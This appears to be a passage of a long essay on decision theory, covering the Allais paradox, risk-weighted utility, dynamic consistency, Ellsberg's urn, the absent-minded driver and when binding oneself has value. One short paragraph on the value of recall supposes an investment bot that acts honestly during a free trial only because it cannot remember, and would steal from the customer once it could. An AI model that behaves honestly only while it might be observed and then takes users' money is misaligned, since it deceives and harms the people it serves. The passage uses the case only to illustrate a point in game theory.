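Many people prefer A to B because they don't want to risk a certain million. They also prefer D to C, since they will probably get nothing either way, and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, 69.2% chose A over B and 57.2% chose D over C. When a later wave repeated the questions, the figures were 63.6% and 62.3%. The pattern is common, but a review of 81 experiments by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, discussed in Conversable Economist's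 *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022), found that it depends heavily on how experimenters set up the choice and that some designs produce the reverse.

No assignment of utilities makes both preferences fit expected utility theory. A has a higher expected utility than B only if

0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.01 × u($0) + 0.10 × u($5 million)

and this is also the condition for C to beat D. Tickets 12–100 add the same amount to both sides of each comparison, so they drop out.

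The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1954 with a story retold in Pearl (2016), *The Sure-Thing Principle*. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He finds that he would buy if he knew one party would win, and also if he knew the other would, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage used this story only to motivate a formal postulate informally. The postulate is about a single choice. If two options have the same result in some event, what that result is should not affect which option one prefers. A and B have the same result on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D, but people with the Allais preferences reverse their choice when that shared result changes from $1 million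 to nothing.

### Turning the preferences into an offer

The businessman asks what he would choose after learning something, and we can ask the same about someone who prefers A to B. The philosopher Rachael Briggs calls such a person Rhoda. An official draws a ticket and tells Rhoda only whether its number is above 11. If it is, which has probability 0.89, she receives $1 million with no further offer. If it isn't, she also receives $1 million, but the official offers to exchange it for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to refuse the exchange amounts to choosing A, and planning to accept it amounts to choosing B.

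Rhoda follows Buchak's rule, which Solomon used to defend causal decision theory and which is called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes, from worst to best, the value is

u(worst) + r(P(middle or best)) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(P(best)) × [u(best) − u(middle)]

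If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Rhoda's r(p) = p² makes her cautious, because squaring a probability between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. Let her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2.

When the offer comes, keeping the million is worth 1. The gamble is worth

(10/11)² × 2 = 1.65

so she accepts. Before the draw, a plan to refuse is worth 1, because it gets her $1 million on every ticket. A plan to accept has a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, so it is worth

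0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901

She therefore prefers to refuse, and would give up as much as 0.0099 of utility to make sure she does. If utility rises in proportion to money up to $1 million, that is $9,900.

The reversal is easier to understand if we separate what she could lose by accepting from what she could gain.

| | Before the draw | When the offer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the risk of getting nothing | 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 | 1 − (10/11)² = 0.1736 |
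| Gain from the chance of $5 million | 0.10² = 0.0100 | (10/11)² = 0.8264 |
| Net effect of accepting | −0.0099 | +0.6529 |

For an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities, the gain is ten times the loss in both columns. For Rhoda, the gain is about half the loss before the draw and almost five times the loss afterwards. Before the draw, she gives much more weight to a 1% risk of losing an otherwise certain $1 million than to a 10% chance of something better. Once she knows that her ticket is one of the first 11, the gamble gives her a very good chance of $5 million.

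Her utilities remain 0, 1 and 2, she always squares probabilities, and she updates her beliefs correctly. The only change is that she can no longer receive the million by drawing a ticket above 11. That possibility matters to her even though accepting or refusing could never have affected it. If those 89 tickets had paid nothing, a plan to accept would have been worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 before the draw, and a plan to refuse 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. She would have wanted to accept all along, so binding herself would have gained her nothing.

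The proof that binding is worthless used the formula P(*n*) × W(*n*) + R for a plan's value, which separates the value of what happens at one choice point from everything else. Under Rhoda's rule, these can't be separated, because the weight of each outcome depends on the probability of doing better elsewhere. Her case passes the three-part test but fails the stricter reading of "unchanged preferences", because her ranking of accepting and refusing reverses.

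### Could the outcomes be different after all?

A sceptic might try to describe the outcomes in more detail, as Gul and Pesendorfer did for the diner. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* examines one such proposal, by Richard Pettigrew. Pettigrew pairs each outcome with the act that led to it and gives each pair a new utility, so that the person's risk-weighted value becomes an ordinary expected utility.

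When applied to Rhoda's plan to accept, the method gives $1 million a new utility of 1.09 and $5 million only 0.2. Once the offer has come, the $5 million gets 1.82. If these were her real utilities, her preferences would have changed, but it would also follow that, before the draw, she valued winning $5 million less than winning $1 million under the same plan. Buchak adds that shifting the original utilities by a constant, which should make no difference, can change how the new utilities rank the outcomes. She thinks the new utilities mix up two separate attitudes, how much a person values an outcome and how much she minds risk. It seems better to say that Rhoda values the money the same throughout.

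### Is the conflict a reason to reject the preferences?

Howard Raiffa presented the Allais choices in two stages in 1968 to show that the usual answers conflict. A person who prefers A to B before the draw, but prefers the gamble after it, wants both to refuse and to accept the same offer. Hammond's general argument for expected utility requires dynamic consistency and consequentialism, the principle that people's choices should depend only on what can still happen. Rhoda satisfies consequentialism and therefore violates dynamic consistency. For Raiffa and Hammond, her willingness to pay to bind herself is a sign of bad preferences.

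If the Allais choices are mistakes, one might expect people to correct them once they understand the principle they have violated. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this in 2022 by asking people which axioms of choice they endorsed, then letting those who had broken an axiom they endorsed revise their choices. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) modifies their experiment and finds that concerns about bias in the original design were well founded. One concern is that the design made the axioms artificially attractive and gave people little reason to reject them.

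In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) keeps the Allais preferences and gives up consequentialism instead. He imagines a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother still prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another. She refuses because he has already had his chance, and the risk he ran still matters to her after it is over.

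*Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* presents the proposal as a rule for updating preferences. A person's later preferences are the earlier ones, conditioned on any risk already borne, so the two always agree. If Rhoda followed this rule, she would still compare 0.9901 with 1 when the offer came, and would refuse. She would not need to bind herself, and her case would fail the first condition of the test.

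The drawback of Machina's rule is that it requires people to let their choices depend on things that can no longer happen. Suppose two people each hold $1 million and receive the same offer, but tickets 12–100 would have paid the first person $1 million and the second nothing. If both have Rhoda's utilities and attitude to risk, then under the rule the first should refuse and the second should accept, although their prospects are now identical. In *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Wakker doubts that attitudes to risk can justify this. Where it seems right in the examples he examines, he attributes that to confounding factors such as an outside commitment. The mother may be such an example, since tossing the coin implied a promise to accept the result, and giving Benjamin a second chance would be unfair to Abigail, whereas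 Rhoda has no obligation to anyone to refuse her offer.

Edward McClennen's answer was resolute choice. His agent also refuses the gamble, but unlike Machina's, she would still prefer it if she faced the same choice afresh (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*). A resolute Rhoda doesn't need to pay for binding either.

### Turning down a bonus

Buchak thinks Rhoda can also be rational if she foresees her choice and plans around it. Binding gets its value from this position, which Briggs argues against in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2020).

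In Briggs's problem, Rhoda may choose between A and B at once, or she may first learn whether her ticket is one of the first 11 and receive a small bonus for doing so. Suppose the bonus adds 0.005 to her utility whatever happens. She knows she will gamble if she learns that the ticket is one of the first 11, so accepting the information and the bonus is worth 0.9901 + 0.005 = 0.9951 to her. Choosing A at once is worth 1, so she turns down both the information and the bonus. But if she had accepted them and then kept the million by choosing A, she would have had 1.005 on every ticket. Briggs concludes that Rhoda's strategy is dominated by another available to her.

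Buchak agrees that choosing a dominated strategy is irrational if the better one is available. But she denies that the better strategy is available to Rhoda if Rhoda treats her future choices as something to predict, because Rhoda then has no time at which she can both choose to take the bonus and settle that she will keep the million. Briggs answers that Rhoda can perform each act when its time comes, and that this is enough to make the whole strategy available.

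The disagreement depends on what an agent is. On one view, which Buchak associates with Hedden's work, an agent is a series of momentary selves, each of which can make only its own decision. The present self can influence later ones much as it can influence other people, by offering rewards, setting penalties or removing options. It is natural for such an agent to bind itself. On the other view, an agent is a single person who lasts through time and can choose whole strategies. Buchak says such an agent should be resolute and take the bonus.

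Buchak compares the first view to a game between two people with Rhoda's preferences, only one of whom knows whether the ticket is among the first 11. The informed player will gamble, so the uninformed player declines the bonus, and both would have preferred the result in which they took the bonus and kept the million. On the standard view, neither player is irrational, because each does the best they can given what the other will do. Buchak thinks the same holds for Rhoda's earlier and later selves, though she admits that anyone who combines this kind of foresight with a ban on dominated sequences must reject her theory.

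Schwarz's objection to Gallow applies to this comparison too, since both players want the same thing. The second also knows more about the ticket, which would usually make her the ideal person to decide, yet the first would pay to stop her. If one thinks Rhoda's two selves belong to one person with one set of aims, it is hard to see why she should treat the later one as an obstacle, and Buchak herself suggests that resolute choice may then be the better answer.

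### Unknown probabilities

Something similar happens to people who dislike not knowing the odds. Hill (2020) uses a version of an example by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are green or black in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and these bets pay the following amounts in millions of dollars:

| Bet | Red | Green | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
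| Green or black | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Red or black | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Green | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Red | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Many people prefer "green or black" to "red or black" because they know "green or black" has exactly a 2/3 chance of winning. They also prefer "red" to "green" because they know "red" has exactly a 1/3 chance. The two pairs of bets differ only in the black column, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle too.

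Suppose an investor judges each bet by the lowest probability of winning that the urn allows, and has utility proportional to money. She holds the bet on green or black. An official will tell her whether the ball is black and, if it isn't, let her switch from green to red. If she hears that it isn't black, the probability of red is at least 1/3, while the probability of green could be as low as 0, so she switches.

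Before the draw, however, a plan to switch is a bet on red or black. That bet might win only 1/3 of the time, so she values it at $3.33 million. She values a plan not to switch at $6.67 million, because it wins 2/3 of the time. She would therefore pay up to $3.33 million to be unable to switch. If not knowing the colour would also keep her from switching, she would pay up to the same amount not to be told whether the ball is black, even though the information is true and free.

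Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that the conflict comes from a mistake in how decision theorists usually formalise the requirement that choices match plans, and that a better version removes it. He argues that information never has negative value for such an agent unless it compromises other information she expected to receive. If he is right, the investor has been comparing her plans in the wrong way, and she loses her reason to avoid the official.

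### What people do when choices come in sequence

People who violate expected utility in a single choice need not depart from their plans. In a 1998 experiment with a related pair of choices that Allais also devised, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden tested four principles that together rule out such reversals. Heimer and colleagues report that people violated only timing independence, which requires them to choose the same way before and after a chance event. This suggests that some people change course once uncertainty clears. But in the experiment reported in *Are Non-Expected Utility individuals really Dynamically Inconsistent?*, most of those who violated expected utility still followed their plans. They behaved as Machina or McClennen would recommend, so they would have had no reason to pay to bind themselves.

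Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to tell such people apart by having them make two decisions about dividing a sum of money, with a chance event in between. Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, used a similar design with unknown probabilities and found that a significant proportion of participants were consistent. Some of these were resolute, some planned around their later choices, and others maximised expected utility.

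Heimer and colleagues provide the best evidence that people want commitment in this setting. In their main experiment, 295 people could bet 50 cents on a fair coin toss. One group could bet only once. The other two groups could bet up to 26 times and stop whenever they liked, but one of them first had to set a total gain and a total loss at which betting would stop automatically. In the group with these binding limits, 94 of 99 people started betting, about 13 percentage points more than in the group that could bet repeatedly without them.

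People planned to stop sooner when losing than when winning, but those free to continue did the opposite. Among those who started betting with binding limits, 84% had planned to stop after a smaller loss than gain. People without limits were more than 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. The same pattern appeared in the records of 187,521 traders at an online brokerage. Traders had to set limits when they opened a position but could change them later, and when they were losing, they most often responded by moving the loss limit further away.

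Heimer and colleagues explain this partly by a mechanism like Rhoda's. A plan to stop after small losses and continue after gains gives a person a small chance of winning a lot. People tend to give small chances too much weight, whereas Rhoda gives them too little, so the plan looks attractive at the start. After a few rounds the remaining chances are no longer so small, and the extra weight disappears. A rule like Rhoda's, which only reweights probabilities, cannot account for the whole pattern, so their explanation also assumes that people measure gains and losses from their starting point and become more willing to gamble when they are behind. They did not test whether the people who wanted limits had the Allais preferences.

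The limits were free, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have paid for them. In simulations based on their preferred model, Heimer and colleagues estimate that someone who foresaw the reversal would pay up to 166% of the stake for one round. Real participants may not have understood so clearly what the limits did for them. In a further experiment with 149 people, some learned before starting that they could override their limits. They were as willing to start betting as people whose limits were binding, but 80.7% of those who reached a limit went on to take more risk.

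## An exit offered to a driver who cannot remember

The proof that binding is worthless assumes that the agent remembers what it has done and learned. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, drop this assumption. In their example, a man sitting in a bar plans his drive home on the motorway. The first exit leads into a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he will have to sleep at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this in advance but can't leave himself a note.

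In game theory, an agent has imperfect recall if it loses information it once had. The driver has an extreme form, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness, because he cannot tell whether he has faced his present choice before.

### Without a coin

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. Since he can't tell the exits apart, he has only two plans. Always leaving yields a payoff of 0 and never leaving yields 1, so he plans never to leave.

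When he later comes to an exit, he cannot tell which one it is. His plan takes him past both, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. Leaving seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, while driving on is worth 1, so he leaves. But he reasons the same way at the first exit, so he leaves there and gets 0. If he foresaw this in the bar, he would pay up to 1 for a lock on the steering that kept him on the motorway.

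The driver passes the three-part test, since he always ranks home above the motel and the motel above the dangerous area. But his preferences do change on the stricter reading, because in the bar he wanted to drive past the first exit, and when he gets there he wants to take it. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that he has learned nothing in between, as he always knew he would reach an exit.

The proof that binding is worthless relies on changing the plan at one choice point and leaving the rest alone. The driver can't do this, because one instruction covers both exits. Changing it to "leave" raises his payoff at the second exit from 1 to 4 but lowers his chance of reaching it from 1 to 0.

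His reasoning at the exit is unstable, however. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that if he realises he would have left at the first exit, he must conclude that this is the first exit and that he should drive on. The lock is needed by a driver who reasons once, starting from his plan, and then acts. A driver who kept changing his mind might be better off without it. If he were equally likely to leave or drive on at each exit, independently of the other, he would get home a quarter of the time and reach the motel a quarter of the time. His average payoff would be 1.25, which is more than the lock would give him.

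### With a coin

Now let the driver toss a biased coin at each exit, and let *p* be the probability that he drives on. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

His expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when *p* is 2/3. Over nine trips, he would on average leave at the first exit three times, get home twice and end up at the motel four times. Randomising helps him, though it does not normally help an expected-utility maximiser. He can get home only by acting differently at the two exits, and a separate toss at each exit makes that possible.

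The coin does not remove the conflict. In those nine trips he comes to the first exit nine times and to the second six times, so when he finds himself at an exit, he gives the first a probability of 9/15 = 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders *p* for this exit and any later one. The trip looks worth

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

This expected payoff is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps *p* at 2/3. But a driver who uses 1/3 from the start gets only 1 on average. While still in the bar, he would therefore pay up to 1/3 for a device that held him to his original plan.

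If he also foresees this revision, his location probabilities change, and he has to revise again. He stops revising only when his probability of driving on is 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, so he would still pay about 0.15 for the device.

### What the driver controls

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit decides only what to do there, so he should hold fixed what he does at the other. Suppose he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. His options are then worth:

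- Leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Driving on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Leaving and driving on are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his plan or to pay for a device that enforces it. If he expected to drive on more than 2/3 of the time at the other exit, leaving would look better, and if he expected to drive on less often, driving on would look better. So 2/3 is the only probability of driving on that he could both expect of himself at the other exit and be willing to follow at this one. Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper contains the same solution, which they developed with help from Aumann, and proves that the best plan is always consistent in this way, but they did not think this settled the matter.

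One weakness is that the driver is now indifferent. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, asks how the driver can be sure that he will use the 2/3 coin if every other choice is just as good. Like Fred, who could say "0" or "1", the driver never has a reason to depart from his plan, but comparing his options at the exit gives him no reason to follow it either. If he broke the tie by always leaving, he would get 0.

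The reply also requires that the driver be able to randomize, for instance by tossing a coin. Without a coin, a driver who expects to drive on at the other exit prefers to leave, while one who expects to leave at the other exit concludes that he is at the first and prefers to drive on so that he can get home. Either way, he prefers the opposite of what he expects to do at the other exit. Aumann and his colleagues did not find this version particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein's *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) maintains that the puzzle is strongest here.

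The main dispute is whether the driver at one exit can also decide what happens at the other. Aumann and his colleagues say he cannot. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should regard a change of mind as a single event when he will face exactly the same situation again.

They also describe a way to give him control of the later exit. Suppose a program in the car drives on with probability 2/3, and at each exit the driver may replace it for the rest of the trip with one that uses 1/3. If he assumes that he kept the program at any earlier exit, replacing it looks worth 1.8 and keeping it 1.6. So he replaces it at the first exit, which he always reaches, and averages 1. Disabling the option beforehand would have been worth 1/3 to him. However, if he realises that he would have replaced the program at the first opportunity, he can infer that this is the first exit and that he should keep it,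 so his reasoning is circular again.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that one should never describe a problem so that the agent faces the same choice twice on one path. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom might reach the first exit, and neither of whom controls the other. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each drives on with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein observe that in another equilibrium, one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. The average payoff is then 2, which the original driver can't achieve, so they doubt that the two problems are the same.

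### Where the driver thinks he is

The probability of 3/5 comes from counting visits to exits. The driver could instead give each trip its original probability and divide it equally among the exits on that trip. A third of all trips include only the first exit and the other two thirds include both, so the first exit gets 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

Philosophers call the two methods thirding and halfing, after the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between awakenings. When she wakes, thirders give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of such awakenings follow heads. Halfers keep it at 1/2, because she already knew that she would wake up.

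The reply from Aumann and his colleagues works only with thirding. If the driver instead assigns a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit, and holds his choice at the other exit fixed, leaving is worth 1/3 × 4 = 1.33. Driving on is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1.67, so he abandons his plan.

Holding the other exit fixed is what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends, since his choice here does not cause his choice there. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), choosing a coin here is evidence that he uses the same coin at both exits. Schwarz shows that this reverses the result. An EDT driver who is a thirder values a coin at

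2 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) / (1 + *p*)

This is the average payoff per exit reached, so a trip that reaches two exits counts twice. It is highest when *p* is about 0.53. An EDT driver who is a halfer counts each trip once, so he gets the same formula as at the bar, 4*p* − 3*p*², and keeps his plan.

The table shows, for each driver, the probability of driving on that he has no reason to change, and what being held to 2/3 instead is worth to him. The last two rows describe a driver who controls his choice at this exit and later ones, but treats the probabilities of where he is now as fixed.

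| What he treats as depending on his choice | Location probabilities | Drives on with probability | Value in the bar | Value of binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This exit only (CDT) | Thirding | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| This exit only (CDT) | Halfing | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| Both exits (EDT) | Thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 | 0.06 |
| Both exits (EDT) | Halfing | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| This exit and later ones | Thirding | 0.44 | 1.19 | 0.15 |
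| This exit and later ones | Halfing | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.08 |

The two zeros occur in every single-agent problem of this kind. As Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, the best plan in such problems is stable for a CDT agent that uses thirding and for an EDT agent that uses halfing.

The other two pairings of these theories can lose money on simple bets. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein's first paper, a traveller makes one stop if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and can't tell the stops apart. At each stop, someone offers a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A CDT halfer values it at 5 cents and accepts. But on tails he accepts twice and loses $2, so he loses 45 cents per trip on average. He would pay up to that much beforehand to be prevented from betting.

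An EDT halfer counts both losses and refuses. An EDT thirder is vulnerable to a different bet, which loses $3 on heads and wins $1 at each stop on tails. He values it at 1/3 × (−$3) + 2/3 × $2, or about 33 cents, but it loses an average of 50 cents per trip.

Even the pairings that can keep the best plan may not lead an agent to it. A thirder values the 2/3 plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 on reaching an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry's companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), accepts that an absentminded person's probabilities may change without new information. If a stranger at each exit will offer the driver a lift worth 1.5, then in the bar he prefers accepting it to following his plan. But a CDT thirder who expects to refuse will refuse at the exit, because he thinks carrying on is worth 1.6. If he had expected to accept, he would have known that he was at the first exit and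 had no reason to refuse. Both policies are stable, so a driver who foresees that he will refuse would pay up to 1/6 to be bound to accept.

These results also depend on how his memory fails. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* considers drivers whose information does not divide the exits into separate groups of indistinguishable exits. For example, a driver might recognise the first exit but, at the second, be unable to tell which one he has reached. Board constructs a case of this general kind in which the driver would depart from the best plan even if he held his other choices fixed.

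Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, combine the driver's solution with the idea, also raised by Neal, that an agent facing Newcomb's problem might be the predictor's simulation. If the agent gives this a probability of 1/2, then under CDT taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both, so the agent doesn't need to bind itself. They extend this result to many problems in which the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act. But in some cases where the prediction jumps suddenly, no reasonable beliefs about one's location always make CDT compatible with the best plan.

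### What memory is worth

The driver would gain much more from a memory than from a lock. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, define the value of recall as an agent's payoff with perfect memory divided by its payoff without it. With a memory the driver always gets home, so his value of recall is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3. The value can be far higher in other games. Suppose someone wins a prize only by choosing left twice and then right twice, and forgets each choice as soon as he makes it. His best strategy is to toss a fair coin each time, which wins with probability 1/16, so his value of recall is 16.

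An agent without a memory may also struggle to find the plan it should bind itself to. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on 61 such problems. A commercial solver that can guarantee the best plan failed on all but the tiny ones, so the team looked for plans that a CDT agent has no reason to change. A method called regret matching found these much faster than standard methods did. But such a plan can be worse than the best one, as the driver's refusal of the lift is.

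An agent that acts alone and always follows the best plan can't lose by gaining a memory, because it can ignore what it remembers, but an agent that deals with other people can lose. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers a customer a free trial. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it behaves honestly, because an attempt to steal would probably expose it before it had any money to take, so the customer can trust it. If the bot gains a memory, it will be honest during the trial and steal afterwards. The customer foresees this and declines the offer, which leaves both of them worse off. Even a bot that cared only about its own gains would therefore pay to be unable to remember.

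Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study agents that can commit to forgetting. A buyer of information wants to inspect it before paying, but after seeing it he has no reason to pay, so the seller won't show it to him. If the buyer can bind himself to forget whatever he doesn't buy, the seller can safely let him look. People cannot do this reliably. Schlegel and Sun suggest that AI agents could, by running on secure hardware that deletes the information and lets the seller check which program is running. However, attackers have found ways to extract data from such hardware.

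## What the cases share, and what they show about rational choice

Each case lacks at least one of the conditions under which binding is worthless, and at least one version of each case passes the three-part test.

| Case | Condition that fails | Three-part test | What binding achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low offer in bargaining | Nobody responds to the agent's plan | Passes | A better offer |
| Ransom demand | Nobody responds to the agent's plan | Passes if binding deters enough attacks | Fewer demands |
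| Newcomb's problem, before the prediction | Nobody predicts the agent | Passes for a CDT agent | A full box |
| Adversarial Offer, after the prediction | Nobody predicts the agent | Passes for a CDT agent | No purchase that loses money on average |
| Satan's apple | The tree is finite | Passes | An end to the acceptances before they become a disaster |
| Self-torturer | The ranking is transitive | Passes if circular preferences count as a ranking | A dial that stops at a tolerable setting |
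| Tempting menu | The menu itself has no value | Passes if the diner would give in and outcomes include the menu | A good meal without the strain of resisting |
| Gamble after a draw | The agent maximises expected utility | Passes | A certain million |
| Forgetful driver | The agent remembers | Passes | The plan he made in the bar |

An agent whose preferences never change can therefore still have good reason to give up something in order to bind itself. The reason depends on which step of the proof fails.

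### Where the proof fails

In several cases the proof fails because other people act on what they expect the agent to do, so binding changes which offers they make. When the agent is bound, the responder gets $6 instead of $1, the kidnapper stays away, and the predictor fills the box. Hume's farmers and the government with a flood plain are further examples. The agent's view of the offer stays the same in all of these cases.

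Eve and the self-torturer need a way to coordinate their own choices, because Eve has no last choice to work back from and the self-torturer's preferences run in a circle. Their problems don't depend on anyone else's response. Hedden compares such cases to a Prisoner's Dilemma between the same person at different times. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither betrays than if both do.

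The buyer of the boxes and Rhoda have a different problem. They value the same act differently beforehand and when they face it. On Monday, the buyer treats Tuesday's purchase as a sign that the box is empty, but on Tuesday he ignores this. The risk of getting nothing bothers Rhoda much less once she can no longer win the million by drawing a high ticket. The proof depended on the two valuations agreeing. The driver's problem is mostly the same, since leaving the motorway looks better from an exit than from the bar. But part of his problem is coordination, because he cannot choose differently at two exits that look alike.

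*Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) adds another example. Someone opens boxes one by one in search of a prize that may not be there. She follows the minmax-regret rule, picking the plan whose worst possible regret is smallest. If she can commit herself and searching is worthwhile, she randomises once at the outset, and if that leads her to open the first box, she plans to continue until she finds the prize or runs out of boxes. But after an empty box, she treats the remaining boxes as a new problem. The belief behind her new choice gives the prize a lower probability than correct updating would, so she tends to stop too early by the standard of her original plan. If she foresees this, she has a reason to pay for a commitment that prevents her from stopping.

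The menu case differs from all of these. Nobody responds to the diner's commitment, she makes only one choice at dinner, and on Gul and Pesendorfer's account she values her possible meals the same way in the morning and at the table. Binding helps her because she no longer has to face the burger. Choosing differently at the table would not help, because if she gives in to the burger, ordering the salad would have been even worse for her.

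Her case depends on counting the menu as part of the outcome, and what to count is partly the theorist's choice. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea (2025) makes this choice explicit by listing the consequences a player cares about before asking whether the player cares only about consequences. In Perea's example, you are about to walk out of an argument with your friend Barbara. You would slam the door if you thought she would have shouted at you had you stayed, and otherwise leave quietly. You care only about consequences if they include what Barbara would have done, but not if they include only what actually happens.

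Describing the consequences in more detail lets the diner pass the test, but it can also remove the conflict that makes binding valuable. Suppose Rhoda's outcomes distinguish "nothing, after giving up a certain million" from plain "nothing", and she dislikes the first so much that this alone explains her plan to refuse the gamble. She would dislike it just as much when the offer came, so she would refuse without being bound.

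### Is it a fault to be unable to bind oneself?

Arntzenius and colleagues defend their view that Eve is unlucky, not irrational, by pointing out that people make one decision at a time. Eve never chooses the whole series of acceptances at once, so a rule that condemned the series but no individual acceptance could not influence her. They also refuse to avoid the puzzle by declaring that decision theory doesn't apply to infinite cases.

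Meacham generalises this defence into the Binding Principle, which holds that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The principle covers only rules whose advice depends on the agent's current beliefs, utilities and options. Without this restriction, it would excuse a rule to maximise expected utility if one can bind oneself and minimise it if one can't.

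Meacham shows that the principle would affect several other disputes, including one over the question "Why aren't you rich?", which supporters of EDT put to supporters of CDT. In Newcomb's problem, EDT agents usually leave with $1,000,000 and CDT agents with $1,000. A supporter of CDT can answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks taking one box is rational. A more effective reply is to find cases in which EDT agents end up worse off, and Meacham discusses two.

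In the first case, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Both EDT and CDT agents take both boxes and usually find only $1,000, while someone who would take only one box whatever they saw usually finds the million.

The second case comes from Arntzenius. The Yankees play ten games against the Red Sox and have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. A CDT agent ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees every time, and can expect to finish $7 ahead. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whatever it hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. It can expect to finish $7 down.

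Under the Binding Principle, neither case counts against EDT, since an EDT agent loses money only because it can't bind itself. If it could, it would commit to one box before looking, and to the Yankees before hearing from the predictor. A CDT agent doesn't have this excuse if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made the prediction before the agent was born. The agent can't cause a different prediction, so it would take both boxes even if it could bind itself. This result is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists.

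Under the principle, it also doesn't count against a theory that it fails to recommend itself. In advance, EDT ranks a plan to take only one transparent box, whatever one sees, above the plan its followers would carry out. CDT's followers take every piece of Satan's apple, though in advance CDT ranks taking only the first 100 pieces higher. The problem disappears if one considers only agents who can bind themselves, because they would commit to a plan that their theory ranks at or near the top.

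Meacham's last example is about indecision. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very reliably, is waiting in the city where she expects him. CDT gives him no stable choice, since any reason to think he will go to Aleppo is a reason to prefer Damascus. In a version by Reed Richter, he starts in the desert halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, and chooses one step at a time. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside. If he follows CDT, he walks towards one city until he begins to believe that Death is there, then turns round, and he keeps doing this for four hours. He would be glad to bind himself to walk to one of the cities, so under the Binding Principle, CDT is not at fault here either.

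### The analogy with mixed acts

Meacham rejects the principle because it resembles an older and less convincing defence of CDT. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Critics complain that CDT gives the man no stable choice between Damascus and Aleppo.
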